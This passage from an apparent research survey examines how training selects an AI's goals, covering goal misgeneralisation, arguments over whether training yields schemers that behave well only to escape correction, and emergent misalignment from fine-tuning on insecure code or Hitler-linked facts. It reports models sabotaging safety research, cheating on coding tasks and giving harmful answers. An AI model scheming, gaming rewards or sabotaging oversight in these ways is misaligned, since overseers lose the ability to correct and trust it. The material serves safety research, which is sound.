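The obvious remedy is to train on situations where the two goals require different behaviour. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, putting the coin in a random place in only 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's test behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find coins anywhere. A maze agent trained to find cheese in a corner needed more varied training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within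 a region around that corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. These effects go in the same direction as those in the copying task, where more varied positions in training favoured the induction head over the positional shortcut.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) measured how common such levels have to be. It calls a level *distinguishing* if a policy can be best for the substitute goal, or *proxy*, without being best for the intended one.

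Standard training draws levels from a fixed mixture and maximises the average score. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, training ends within 0.01 of the best possible average, and 0.5% of the levels distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. A policy that always pursues the proxy then loses at most 0.005 on average, so training may produce it. If 90% of the levels after release are distinguishing, and pursuing the proxy can lower the score by more than 0.8 in each, that policy can score more than 0.72 below the best possible average.

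The alternative is to choose training levels by *regret*, the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's own. For policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$, with $V$ as the expected score, it is

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

One part of the training program, the adversary, searches for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on them. If the agent runs past the cheese on some level, its regret there is high, so it gets more levels of that kind. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a guarantee that standard training lacks: if a policy's worst-case regret is within 0.01 of the lowest possible, its score will be within 0.01 of the best possible on any mixture of the levels available to the adversary.

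They tested this in three small maze games. In two of them, the proxies for finding the cheese were going to a corner and going to a dish. In the third, the agent needed keys to open chests, and the proxy was collecting more keys than it needed. The table gives the share of distinguishing levels that was enough to prevent or largely prevent goal misgeneralisation:

| Game | Fixed random mixture | Levels chosen by regret |
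|---|---|---|
| CoinRun (Langosco and colleagues) | 2%, the smallest share tried above zero | Not tested |
| Cheese in the corner | About 10% | 1% with every method, 0.001% with the best |
| Cheese on a dish | About 1% | 0.001% with the best method |
| Keys and chests | About 10% | 0.001% with the best method |

The best method edited levels with high regret to make similar ones. It relied on a separate program that calculated the best possible score on every level, and developers usually lack such a program. When the researchers instead estimated that score from the agent's own best attempts, the same method did worse than the fixed mixture on keys and chests. The agent rarely scored well on distinguishing levels by chance, so the estimates were too low and the regret looked small. When the original mixture contained no distinguishing levels, editing helped only if it could create some.

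These results support premise 3 for small agents with two known candidate goals. As with algorithms, changing the data changes the outcome in a predictable direction. The threshold is much less predictable, since it differed by a factor of ten between two similar mazes. The regret method also assumes that the reward is correct on the rare levels that matter, which in the code example would be the programs with bugs that the engineer can't find.

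### Counting schemers

In all these games, the wrong goal showed itself as soon as the coin or the cheese moved. A *schemer* would be harder to detect, because it behaves well in training in order to serve other ends later. Joe Carlsmith, in a report called *Scheming AIs*, sets out a "counting argument" for expecting training to produce schemers:

1. A model that earns high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. If training rewards collecting gold coins, the model has to want the coins, something that closely tracks them, or the reward itself.
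2. A schemer can have any of a very wide range of long-term goals, because many such goals would give it a reason to earn reward now.
3. So there are more possible schemers that perform well in training than possible non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

The second premise is that scheming is a sensible strategy for the model, for instance because good behaviour in training protects its goal from being changed.

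Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and is hesitant about its last inference, which doesn't account for how strongly training selects among goals. Suppose there are $2^{100}$ schemer-like goals for every other goal, a ratio he made up for illustration. If each step of training can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 extra steps can overcome that ratio, and a very large training run can easily include them.

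Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion. They argue that networks that generalise have to compute fairly specific functions, while networks that overfit (fit the training data but fail on new inputs) can do almost anything outside that data. More networks therefore overfit than generalise, so by this reasoning we should expect training to produce one that overfits. For the digit adder trained on 55 pairs, there are 19⁴⁵ (more than 10⁵⁷) ways to fill in the other 45 answers with numbers from 0 to 18, and only one of them is ordinary addition.

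Networks usually generalise. Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Networks can also overfit. Other researchers deliberately trained networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training must therefore avoid such networks for a reason unrelated to how many there are.

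They trace the mistake to the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any. The problem with this rule is that its answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If we count individual goals, a schemer is almost certain. Carlsmith's report distinguishes schemers from three kinds of non-schemer, so if we count kinds of model, the probability is 25%. If we count only scheming and not scheming, it is 50%.

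The parody and the criticism of indifference are both objections to the step from premise 3 to premise 4. Both can hold even if there are vastly more possible schemers. The sorting experiments also suggest that this step is unreliable, since rescaling one layer's starting weights changed which algorithm training favoured but not which algorithms were possible.

Belrose and Pope also object to the first two premises, which treat goals as separate, countable items. This makes most sense if a model has something like a slot for its goal, whose contents could change while the rest of the model stayed the same. They think it more likely that networks learn many habits that different contexts trigger, and that a "goal" is our summary of the resulting behaviour. On that view, training never chooses from a list of goals. Belrose describes this objection as an argument in the alternative, aimed at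 people who still accept some form of indifference reasoning. Someone who thinks models have goal slots can therefore still accept the parody.

In reply, Carlsmith says he finds a hazier version of the argument most persuasive. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think that training avoids them. He compares this to guessing where Bob ate in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. The ratio has some bearing on the guess, but it doesn't make a Chinese meal ten times as likely, since Bob may prefer Mexican food.

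He accepts that the same reasoning would once have led people to take overfitting seriously, and thinks they would have been right to before they had evidence. The discovery that networks generalise is evidence against scheming only if whatever prevents overfitting also works against schemers. It may not, because a schemer pursues the same goal before and after release, whereas an overfitting network has no consistent rule for both training data and new inputs.

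Belrose and Pope think their criticism also applies to the hazy version, because that version still spreads probability over an ill-defined set of "ways". Their objection seems right when the hazy argument is used to derive a particular probability. The argument is still a reason to investigate scheming, but it isn't a selection rule. It applies in much the same way to any optimiser or architecture, so a developer can't use it to predict which of two training runs is more likely to produce a schemer.

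### Would a schemer be simpler?

The simplicity argument claims that training favours simple goals, so it doesn't rely on indifference. If that is right, and almost any long-term goal can motivate scheming, then training can select the simplest from a very large set. The goals open to a non-schemer are more limited, so the simplest of them is probably more complex than the simplest goal that motivates scheming.

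Whether training favours simple goals depends on what "simple" means. Carlsmith distinguishes several meanings. One is the length of the program needed to reproduce the model's algorithm in a language such as Python, which varies with the choice of language. Another is the number of parameters (adjustable weights) that the network itself uses. He prefers this one, partly because it suggests why training would favour simplicity, since parameters not used to store a goal can help to earn reward. People also sometimes call a hypothesis simple just because they already consider it probable. In that sense, the claim that training favours simple goals is trivially true and predicts nothing.

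Carlsmith then estimates how many parameters a schemer could save. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes at most about a million parameters. Even leaving out honesty entirely would then save only about a millionth of the model's parameters.

But a capable schemer has to understand what its trainers want, so it can't leave that out. A simpler goal can save parameters only in how the model marks one of its existing concepts as its goal. If the model has $2^{50}$ concepts, about a thousand trillion, it can give each one a different 50-bit label. At one parameter per bit, a simpler goal saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. This rough calculation assumes that the label for the non-schemer's goal is about average length.

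The extra reasoning that scheming requires could easily cancel out such a small saving. A schemer has to work out why earning reward serves its real aims and when defecting would serve them better. In a transformer whose residual stream holds 10,000 numbers per token, one extra MLP neuron needs about 20,000 weights to read from the stream and write back to it, which is 400 times the saving. The extra reasoning also takes time. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so reasoning about when to defect either uses layers that could have worked on the task or makes the model's written reasoning longer. Carlsmith thinks training might well favor a non-schemer despite substantial drawbacks, and he calls this a key source of hope.

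The simplicity argument also implies that if "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, and training selected strongly for simplicity, we should expect a schemer that wants hydrogen even if its training was all about gold coins. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions. A goal closely related to the training task seems more likely, perhaps because training makes related concepts easier to use as goals. But that would also make the intended goal easier to adopt.

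In the regression experiments, Wurgaft and colleagues could estimate the difference in complexity between the two predictors because they could write both as programs. Nobody can yet write such programs for two versions of a language model that differ only in their goals.

### Volume instead of number

Counting would be better justified if we counted something that training favours. *Singular learning theory*, the theory of Bayesian learning that *You Are What You Eat* cites, measures the volume of weight settings that give nearly the same performance. The talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* summarises the idea as explaining generalisation by *degeneracy*, meaning that the weights can change in some directions without increasing the loss.

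Suppose a network has two weights, each between −1 and 1. If its loss is $w_1^2+w_2^2$, both weights have to be close to zero for the loss to be low, and only about 0.008% of the possible settings have a loss below 0.0001. If its loss is just $w_1^2$, the second weight doesn't matter, and 1% of the settings have a loss that low. In general, the share of settings with a loss within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum shrinks roughly as $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$. The exponent $\lambda$, called the *learning coefficient*, is 1 in the first case and ½ in the second. A solution with a lower coefficient is simpler in the sense that its weights need less precise values.

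After $n$ examples, a Bayesian learner prefers the solution with the lower *free energy*, which is approximately

$$F \approx nL+\lambda\ln n,$$

where $L$ is the solution's average loss. This is how a simpler, less accurate solution can win. A proxy with a higher loss but a lower coefficient has the advantage as long as

$$n\,(L_{\text{proxy}}-L_{\text{intended}})<(\lambda_{\text{intended}}-\lambda_{\text{proxy}})\ln n.$$

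Suppose the proxy adds 1 nat of loss on each distinguishing example and its coefficient is lower by 5. The proxy is then favored until about 54,500 examples if one in a thousand is distinguishing, but only until about 4,200 if one in a hundred is. If none is, the difference in loss is zero and the proxy is favored however long training lasts.

This closely resembles the loss-complexity account of in-context regression, and it fits the direction of the maze results. More distinguishing levels favoured the intended goal, and much longer training made the standard method slightly more robust in the game with the dish. But to apply the formula to goals, we have to make several assumptions:

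- Training behaves like a Bayesian learner that compares all possible weight settings. A real optimiser follows one path, and its starting point can matter, as it did in the sorting task.
- The examples are numerous and independent, and they come from a fixed source. In reinforcement learning, the agent's own behaviour affects which situations it encounters.
- Each goal corresponds to its own region of weight settings, with a loss and a coefficient that researchers can measure.
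- The proxy is the simpler solution. The theory doesn't imply this, and if the intended goal had the lower coefficient, it would win even without distinguishing examples.

The formula can therefore explain how a proxy might win but can't predict which proxy will. *You Are What You Eat* itself argues that researchers still need to develop the statistical foundations connecting structure in the data to structure in the model. Its more immediate conclusion, that standard testing can't assure safety, doesn't depend on free energy, since the 7 + 5 example is enough to support it.

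### Where the comparison with algorithms fails

Researchers could easily list candidate goals for the games because they had built each game around an obvious proxy. Candidate goals are much harder to list for an assistant that is rewarded when people rate its answers highly. It might aim to help the user, please the rater, sound confident or keep the conversation going, and any of these aims could apply only in some situations or cover any length of time. Researchers can miss candidate algorithms even in arithmetic, as they did with Llama's method for adding months, but they could at least recognise that method once they had examined the model.

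With goals, it isn't always clear what such an examination should look for. The formal definition of goal misgeneralisation that Langosco and colleagues use starts by asking whether a system is pursuing a goal at all. It compares two explanations for a path $\tau$ through a level. One explanation is an agent pursuing some reward $R$, and the other is a "device" that follows a fixed policy $d$ without any aim:

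$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

$\eta$ is the prior probability of each reward or device. A policy misgeneralises if its reward in the test is low and the agent explanation fits its paths better on average than the device explanation. Whether a policy counts as misgeneralising therefore depends on the priors, which the observer has to choose. This criterion also doesn't determine which goal the agent has. If "reach the right-hand end" and "reach the wall" make a path equally likely, observing that path leaves the odds between them unchanged.

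More varied tests can rule out some of these explanations, but there may always be others. The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a similar problem about frogs. A frog that snaps at flies also snaps at small black dots, so where most such dots are flies, its behaviour fits both the description that it targets flies and the description that it targets dots. Belrose and Pope conclude that nothing about the frog beyond its behaviour makes one description correct. Even if they are right, the two descriptions lead to different predictions about what the frog would do in a room full of black paper dots, and a forecast needs to capture such differences.

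Finding something inside the network that looks like a goal may not settle the question either. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes several plans for an operation and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. The classifier looks like the system's goal, but it can choose only among the plans the language model proposes. If it had vastly more plans to choose from, it might pick one in which the staff keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate, because it has learned only what past lawsuits had in common. Someone who found the classifier and concluded that the system's goal was to avoid lawsuits might wrongly expect the system to pursue that goal in clever and flexible ways.

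These problems make goals harder to identify than algorithms, but the selection rules could still apply. A system that understands its own training creates a deeper problem. Suppose the CoinRun agent wanted to reach the end of the level, but knew that training would change its weights if it ignored coins. It would collect every coin, wherever the researchers put it. So would an agent that wanted to maximise hydrogen, if it expected a chance to do so later. Both would score as well as an agent that wanted coins, so the loss could no longer distinguish the three goals. By contrast, a single training pair such as 7 + 5 can distinguish the two kinds of addition.

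Adding distinguishing levels worked in all the games, but it would then stop working. Choosing levels by regret wouldn't help either, because the agent would have low regret on every level the adversary could produce. The proof by Abdel Sadek and colleagues would still hold, but only for those levels, and the agent would be waiting for a situation outside them. Developers could make the method work again only by making some training situations indistinguishable from real use.

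Selection rules from toy tasks might still matter if a model acquires its goals before it understands its training. More varied data at that stage could favour the intended goal, as it did in CoinRun. But language models learn a lot about how developers train AI systems from pretraining text, before reinforcement learning begins, so this stage may be short or may not exist.

The CoinRun agents had no information about their training, so we can't infer from their behaviour how selection works in a system that has such information. Scheming also requires a model to have goals for what happens after training. Because dispositions don't require such goals, researchers can study how training selects dispositions such as emergent misalignment in existing language models without first showing that those models have long-term goals.

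## Predicting the dispositions that fine-tuning gives a language model

Premise 4 is that toy results can inform forecasts of a model's goals. Nobody can yet test forecasts of a language model's long-term goals, so the closest test uses dispositions instead. Researchers fine-tune a model on examples of one bad habit, then check which other habits it has acquired.

### Insecure code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer ordinary programming requests with code containing security holes. The users hadn't asked for the holes, and the answers didn't mention them. The resulting models also gave harmful answers in conversations unrelated to code, including praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow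 domain.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls from the original study. In one, the requests were the same as in the main experiment, but the answers contained secure code. In the other, the answers kept the security holes, but the users asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original tests. The second result is more surprising because the training answers were identical to those in the main experiment.

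The effect also occurs in large models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared training on insecure and secure code in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two open models, Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters and Qwen3.5 with 397 billion. Alignment scores fell in all four after training on insecure code. None of these models is at the frontier now, but they are much closer to it than most of the models whose mechanisms researchers have traced.

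How often these models misbehave is harder to establish. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on three fine-tunes, one each for medicine, finance and sports. Each answered 168 questions from other domains eight times, and 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the answers were misaligned. But such rates depend heavily on the judge, usually another language model that classifies the answers. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues had 547,156 answers judged in two ways. Their own procedure classified 25.4% as unsafe, while the procedure from the original study classified only 4.3% as misaligned. A rate therefore means little by itself, though comparisons that use the same judge can still be informative.

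There are also doubts about what the rates measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of capability. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned models on human-written chemistry answers from a question-and-answer website. The most down-voted answers caused broad misalignment, and the most up-voted ones did too, to a lesser degree. Some of the effect may therefore come from models losing their earlier safety training, whatever the new data contain. This can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers after training on secure code.

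### Three readings of the same examples

The insecure-code data fit at least two dispositions about equally well: a narrow one to write insecure code, and a broad one to cause harm in general. The two lead to different answers only on questions that aren't in the training data, just as the two kinds of addition give different answers to 7 + 5. Neural networks can learn very specific exceptions, so it is puzzling that fine-tuning so often produces the broad disposition.

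Owain Evans, one of the original researchers, offers an explanation based on simplicity in a 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for the 80,000 Hours Podcast. An assistant that sabotages Python code but is kind and honest about everything else would be a very odd character, and pretraining text contains hardly anyone like it. A generally malicious character is more familiar, so training reaches it more easily. Evans adds that researchers don't have a full explanation.

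The obvious remedy is to mix in good examples. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard test questions were misaligned, and fewer than 2.1% of GPT-4.1's. The models seemed to have learned only the narrow disposition to write insecure code.

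The researchers then asked the same questions with a *system prompt*, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, that told the model to format its answer as a Python string:

| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o, misaligned answers | GPT-4.1, misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

These models had learned a third disposition, to cause many kinds of harm when the prompt resembles the harmful training examples. Dubiński and colleagues call this *conditional misalignment*. They also trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes. Every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient, and every other dish was safe. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary test questions. Its answers were also harmless when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

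Reasoning from toy tasks explains much of this. An ordinary conversation is evidence against "cause harm everywhere", just as a level with the coin on a side path is evidence against "go to the end". But ordinary conversations can't distinguish the narrow disposition from the conditional one, because neither causes harm there. To distinguish them, the mixture would need harmless answers to ordinary questions in code format. Even then, the model could connect the harm to some other feature of the bad examples, which developers would also have to anticipate.

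That feature can be superficial. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but a difference in length between the good and bad examples explained most of the apparent cure.

As the share of insecure code in the fine-tuning data rose, the average rate of misalignment under the coding prompt rose too, but on some questions misalignment peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. Dubiński and colleagues trained extra models from different random seeds to check that this wasn't noise. A forecast of the average could therefore be wrong about the direction of change on a particular question.

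### A line between two rates

Mukherjee and colleagues looked for a numerical rule. A *persona*, as they use the word, is a pattern of behaviour that a few words can describe, such as "unsafe" or "sycophantic" (agreeing with users whatever they claim). After fine-tuning a model on one subject, they measured how often it showed the persona on that subject (the in-domain rate $p_{\text{in}}$) and on another (the out-of-domain rate $p_{\text{out}}$). The two rates approximately followed

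$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$, the *probit* function, converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. The intercept $\alpha$ and slope $\beta$ are constants for each pair of subjects. A higher slope means a given increase in the habit in the training domain brings a larger increase outside it.

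The study used five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: two sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Falcon Mamba-7B, which isn't a transformer. For the unsafe persona, the models were trained on dangerous advice about either medicine or extreme sports, then tested on the other subject and on cooking, cybersecurity, home repairs and social life. For sycophancy, they were trained to agree with false claims about law or medicine.

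The researchers varied the learning rate over six orders of magnitude. For the larger Qwen model, they also varied settings such as the number of examples, the length of training and weight decay. For each of the 14 pairs of subjects in the main results, a single line fitted all five models with an $R^2$ of at least 0.9.

To test whether lines that fit finished runs well could also make forecasts, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted each line to four models and predicted the fifth. The median $R^2$ was 0.67 for unsafe answers and 0.94 for sycophancy. Seven of the 50 tests on unsafe answers had a negative $R^2$, meaning the prediction was worse than using the held-out model's own average. The median error was about 10 percentage points for both personas, so the gap in median $R^2$ makes the unsafe forecasts look less accurate than they were.

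OLMo was the clearest exception, with a slope of 0.16 when models were trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine. The other four models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66, so a line fitted to them would overstate how much OLMo's medical advice worsens as its sports advice gets worse.

### Changing the slope

Most training settings moved a model along its line without changing the slope. In the larger Qwen model, weight decay changed the slope by at most 0.13, as did *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), a kind of fine-tuning that restricts each weight update to a few directions. These settings can make out-of-domain harm rarer, but mainly by making the model learn less of the habit it was trained on.

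The choice of layers had a larger effect. Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned only the first three layers of a model or only the last three. For unsafe medical advice tested on home repairs, training the first three layers gave a slope of 0.63 and training the last three gave 0.37. To see what this difference means, suppose that both lines have an intercept of −0.5. (The fitted lines have their own intercepts.) If 84% of the medical answers are unsafe, $\Phi^{-1}(0.84)$ is 0.99. With a slope of 0.63, the right-hand side of the formula is −0.5 + 0.63 × 0.99 = 0.12, which corresponds to an out-of-domain rate of 55%. The table gives the results for two other in-domain rates as well:

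| Unsafe medical answers | Unsafe home-repair answers, slope 0.63 | Unsafe home-repair answers, slope 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 13% | 19% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 84% | 55% | 45% |

On these assumptions, a lower slope helps only when the habit is strong. The real runs showed a similar pattern. In pairs of early-layer and late-layer runs whose in-domain rates were within two percentage points of each other, late-layer training lowered the out-of-domain rate by a median of only 2 points. In the pairs where both in-domain rates were at least 50%, the median reduction was 28 points.

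Late-layer training gave lower slopes for unsafe advice in all ten pairs of subjects. The same pattern appeared when the larger Qwen model learned to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and the researchers scored it against reference answers, so it isn't limited to personas or language-model judges. Sycophancy, however, spread to other subjects at nearly the same rate as in the training domain, whichever layers the researchers trained.

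Nobody knows why the layers matter. One guess is that the features behind broad behaviour are easier to change in early layers. But when the researchers added an "unsafe" direction to the activations without changing the weights, adding it to the middle layers had the strongest effect, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth.

### What the line can forecast

To use the line, a developer must first fine-tune several language models on the same subject and measure their behaviour on both subjects. The developer then fine-tunes the new model, measures its in-domain rate and reads the other rate off the line. This saves one round of testing, but the developer can make the forecast only after training, whereas the max-sum ratio in the copying task is available before training.

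No toy task supplied the intercept or the slope, but the form of the equation came from simpler systems. Miller and colleagues found in 2021 that the accuracy of classifiers on familiar and unfamiliar data follows a probit line, and Mukherjee and colleagues adapted this to personas. Their result is a numerical forecast in the sense used for the levels of transfer, but researchers calibrated it on language models of similar size. Whether the same lines hold for frontier models is an open question.

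An error of 10 percentage points is also too large for many safety decisions. Evans points out in the interview with Qureshi that if a billion people use a model every month, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of serious misbehaviour affects many of them. A forecast with that much error can't distinguish a model that misbehaves once in a thousand conversations from one that does so once in fifty.

Zhang and colleagues tried to predict how harmless a model's answers to different questions would be after narrow fine-tuning. They used a simple regression on the activations that each question produced in the model before fine-tuning. It explained 20–50% of the variation between questions, so part of the outcome is already present in the original model. But they had to train the regression on the fine-tuned model's scores for other questions, so this forecast also depends on a finished run.

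Neither forecast would have revealed that training on insecure code leads a model to praise Nazis. Researchers have to choose the persona and the test questions before measuring any rate, just as they have to list the candidate algorithms in a toy task.

### What sort of character writes this code?

According to the persona selection model, later training refines one of the characters that a language model learned in pretraining, the Assistant, which is the one users talk to. This offers a way to generate candidate dispositions. To predict the effect of a training example, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt. Training should make the Assistant more like that character. For example, a person who slips security holes into other people's code is probably malicious in other ways, so a model trained to do this becomes more malicious in general.

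In the strictest form of this view, which its proponents think is somewhat too strong, fine-tuning works like Bayesian updating on the Assistant's character. Some invented numbers show how this could favour the broad disposition. Suppose the model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 for a helpful character over a generally malicious one, and a million to 1 over one who sabotages code but is otherwise kind. The helpful character writes insecure code by accident 1% of the time, while the other two write it 90% of the time. Each insecure answer multiplies the odds of each bad character relative to the helpful one by 90. After two such answers, the generally malicious character is about eight times as likely as the helpful one. It is still 1,000 times as likely as the kind saboteur, and further insecure code can't change that ratio, because both write it equally often.

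If the user asks for insecure code, a helpful character will write it too. The answer is then equally likely under all three characters, so it doesn't change their odds. This explains why requesting insecure code removed the broad misalignment in the original experiment's second control. *Inoculation prompting* uses the same idea. Developers add an instruction to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour acceptable. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

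The persona account also covers cases in which the training data contain nothing harmful. After researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it began to say that the United States has 38 states, as the country did in the late nineteenth century. Evans describes a model trained on 90 biographical facts, such as a favourite composer, that together pointed to Adolf Hitler. Each fact was harmless and would have passed a filter that checks examples separately, but the model came to identify as Hitler and express his political views.

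Marks and colleagues also cite causal evidence from work on GPT-4o, which found an internal feature, a direction in the activations, that became more active in emergently misaligned versions of the model. Strengthening this feature increased the misaligned behaviour, and weakening it reduced the behaviour. The feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, so fine-tuning seems to have drawn on something the model had already learned in pretraining.

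### When the request becomes a trigger

Models fine-tuned on the control data, in which the request is legitimate, can still give misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on those examples and then worded the test questions like the training prompts, as material for a class. On average, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, compared with almost none for GPT-4.1 trained on secure code. For GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3%.

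Inoculation prompts had a similar side effect. In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without that prompt, most of the resulting models rarely or never called themselves Hitler, even when the question used the distinctive format of the training examples. With the prompt, they did so in nearly all their answers to that question. The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back at substantial rates.

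If fine-tuning only changed how the model represents the Assistant's character, an instruction with the opposite meaning shouldn't have this effect. The models may have learned to associate the persona with particular words, much as the copying network associated an answer with a position. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", which appear only in certain contexts. That would make the idea of a persona less useful for forecasting, because forecasters must also predict what triggers it.

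Random seeds mattered too. With the system prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some inoculated models never identified as Hitler, while others did so 90% of the time, even though every run used the same training data and architecture. As with the networks trained on 94 Markov chains, knowing everything about the training conditions wouldn't have been enough to predict the outcome of a single run.

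Inoculation worked better when the model was trained on its own answers. With the inoculation prompt present, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned replies 11.6% of the time after training on its own deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. Results from ordinary fine-tuning may therefore overstate the problem in reinforcement learning, which also trains a model on its own answers. But the advantage didn't appear in every model the researchers tried.

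### How complete is the persona account?

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an AI assistant's behaviour personas explain. At one extreme, all the assistant's goal-directed behaviour comes from the simulated character, and the language model only simulates it. At the other, the model has aims of its own and plays the Assistant for as long as that serves them. In between, a simple learned mechanism switches between personas, and this might keep users engaged even though no single persona has that aim.

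One experiment by Marks and colleagues counts against treating the trained model as a pure predictor of text. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was about to flip a coin to decide between a task the model prefers and a harmful one it disfavours. The model continued the message with the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. Over many versions of this test, the pretrained model it was built on gave the two results about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences affected what the model wrote even though the Assistant wasn't speaking in that text. Marks and colleagues think this is consistent with several of the competing views.

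One of their arguments that the persona account is complete resembles the point about reuse of existing circuits. Pretraining has already produced machinery for simulating people with aims, and adapting it is easier than building new machinery. Another is that post-training, the training after pretraining, may mostly draw out abilities the model already has. They think this could become less true as developers do much more post-training, because the model will have more room to learn something new. They are less sure how scale will affect the tendency to reuse personas. Post-training grew a great deal in 2025, and their impression is that the persona account didn't become a worse guide, but they offer no measurement of this.

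OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, bears on both concerns. If the Assistant draws on what the model has read about AI systems, training the model on stories about well-behaved AIs should improve the Assistant's conduct. Tice and colleagues had found such an effect earlier in 2026, and Marks and colleagues cite it as a reason to give models better role models. OpenAI tested whether the effect persists after the kind of training that reasoning models receive.

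The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the aligned action in a difficult situation, a second copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the misaligned action, and a third on neither set. This stage, called *midtraining*, comes between pretraining and the final stages. All three copies then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, without any safety training.

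The results depended on how closely the test resembled the documents:

- On multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios, the copies scored in the expected order, with the aligned documents best and the misaligned ones worst. The gap was smaller on questions from a safety textbook, which were slightly less similar.
- On most tests in conversation, the aligned and misaligned documents led to similar scores. Both copies did at least as well as the one that had read neither, and on one benchmark the copy with the misaligned documents behaved better than the copy with the aligned ones.
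- On tests in which the model acted as an agent, for example by attempting impossible coding tasks where it could cheat, the three copies didn't differ significantly on average.

More reinforcement learning improved almost all the scores in conversation and had a larger effect than the documents. OpenAI suggests that training on text about alignment, whether positive or negative, might make the subject more salient to the model, but describes the results as preliminary. The documents contained about 340 million tokens, far fewer than ordinary pretraining uses, and other kinds of text might have a more lasting effect.

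This is evidence against a simple version of the persona account, in which the Assistant takes on the character of whatever AIs it has read about, but it isn't strong evidence against the general idea. A story about a fictional AI gives the model less information about the Assistant than an example of the Assistant's own answers does, and emergent misalignment involves examples of those answers. However, the persona account doesn't specify how much each kind of evidence should count. It was compatible with either a large or a small effect of the documents, so it couldn't have been used to predict OpenAI's result.

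Reinforcement learning doesn't always improve a model's behaviour either. In the interview with Qureshi, Evans describes an Anthropic study in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks in a realistic training environment. The cheating generalised to broader misalignment, and when the researchers used the model in a real codebase, it tried to sabotage their safety research. The behaviour that the reward favours seems to matter more than the amount of reinforcement learning.

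### Which toy variables carry over

Of the variables that affect algorithm selection in toy tasks, the content of the training data has the best evidence of also affecting language models. Adding ordinary conversations to insecure code, or a legitimate request to the prompts, changed which disposition appeared, and these changes mostly make sense given which interpretations fit the examples. But this evidence is qualitative, and nobody has shown that a quantity like the max-sum ratio, computed from the data alone, predicts the switch from broad to conditional misalignment. In regression, diversity is the number of slopes. It is harder to define here, because a thousand varied conversations may do nothing to rule out a disposition triggered by a Python string.

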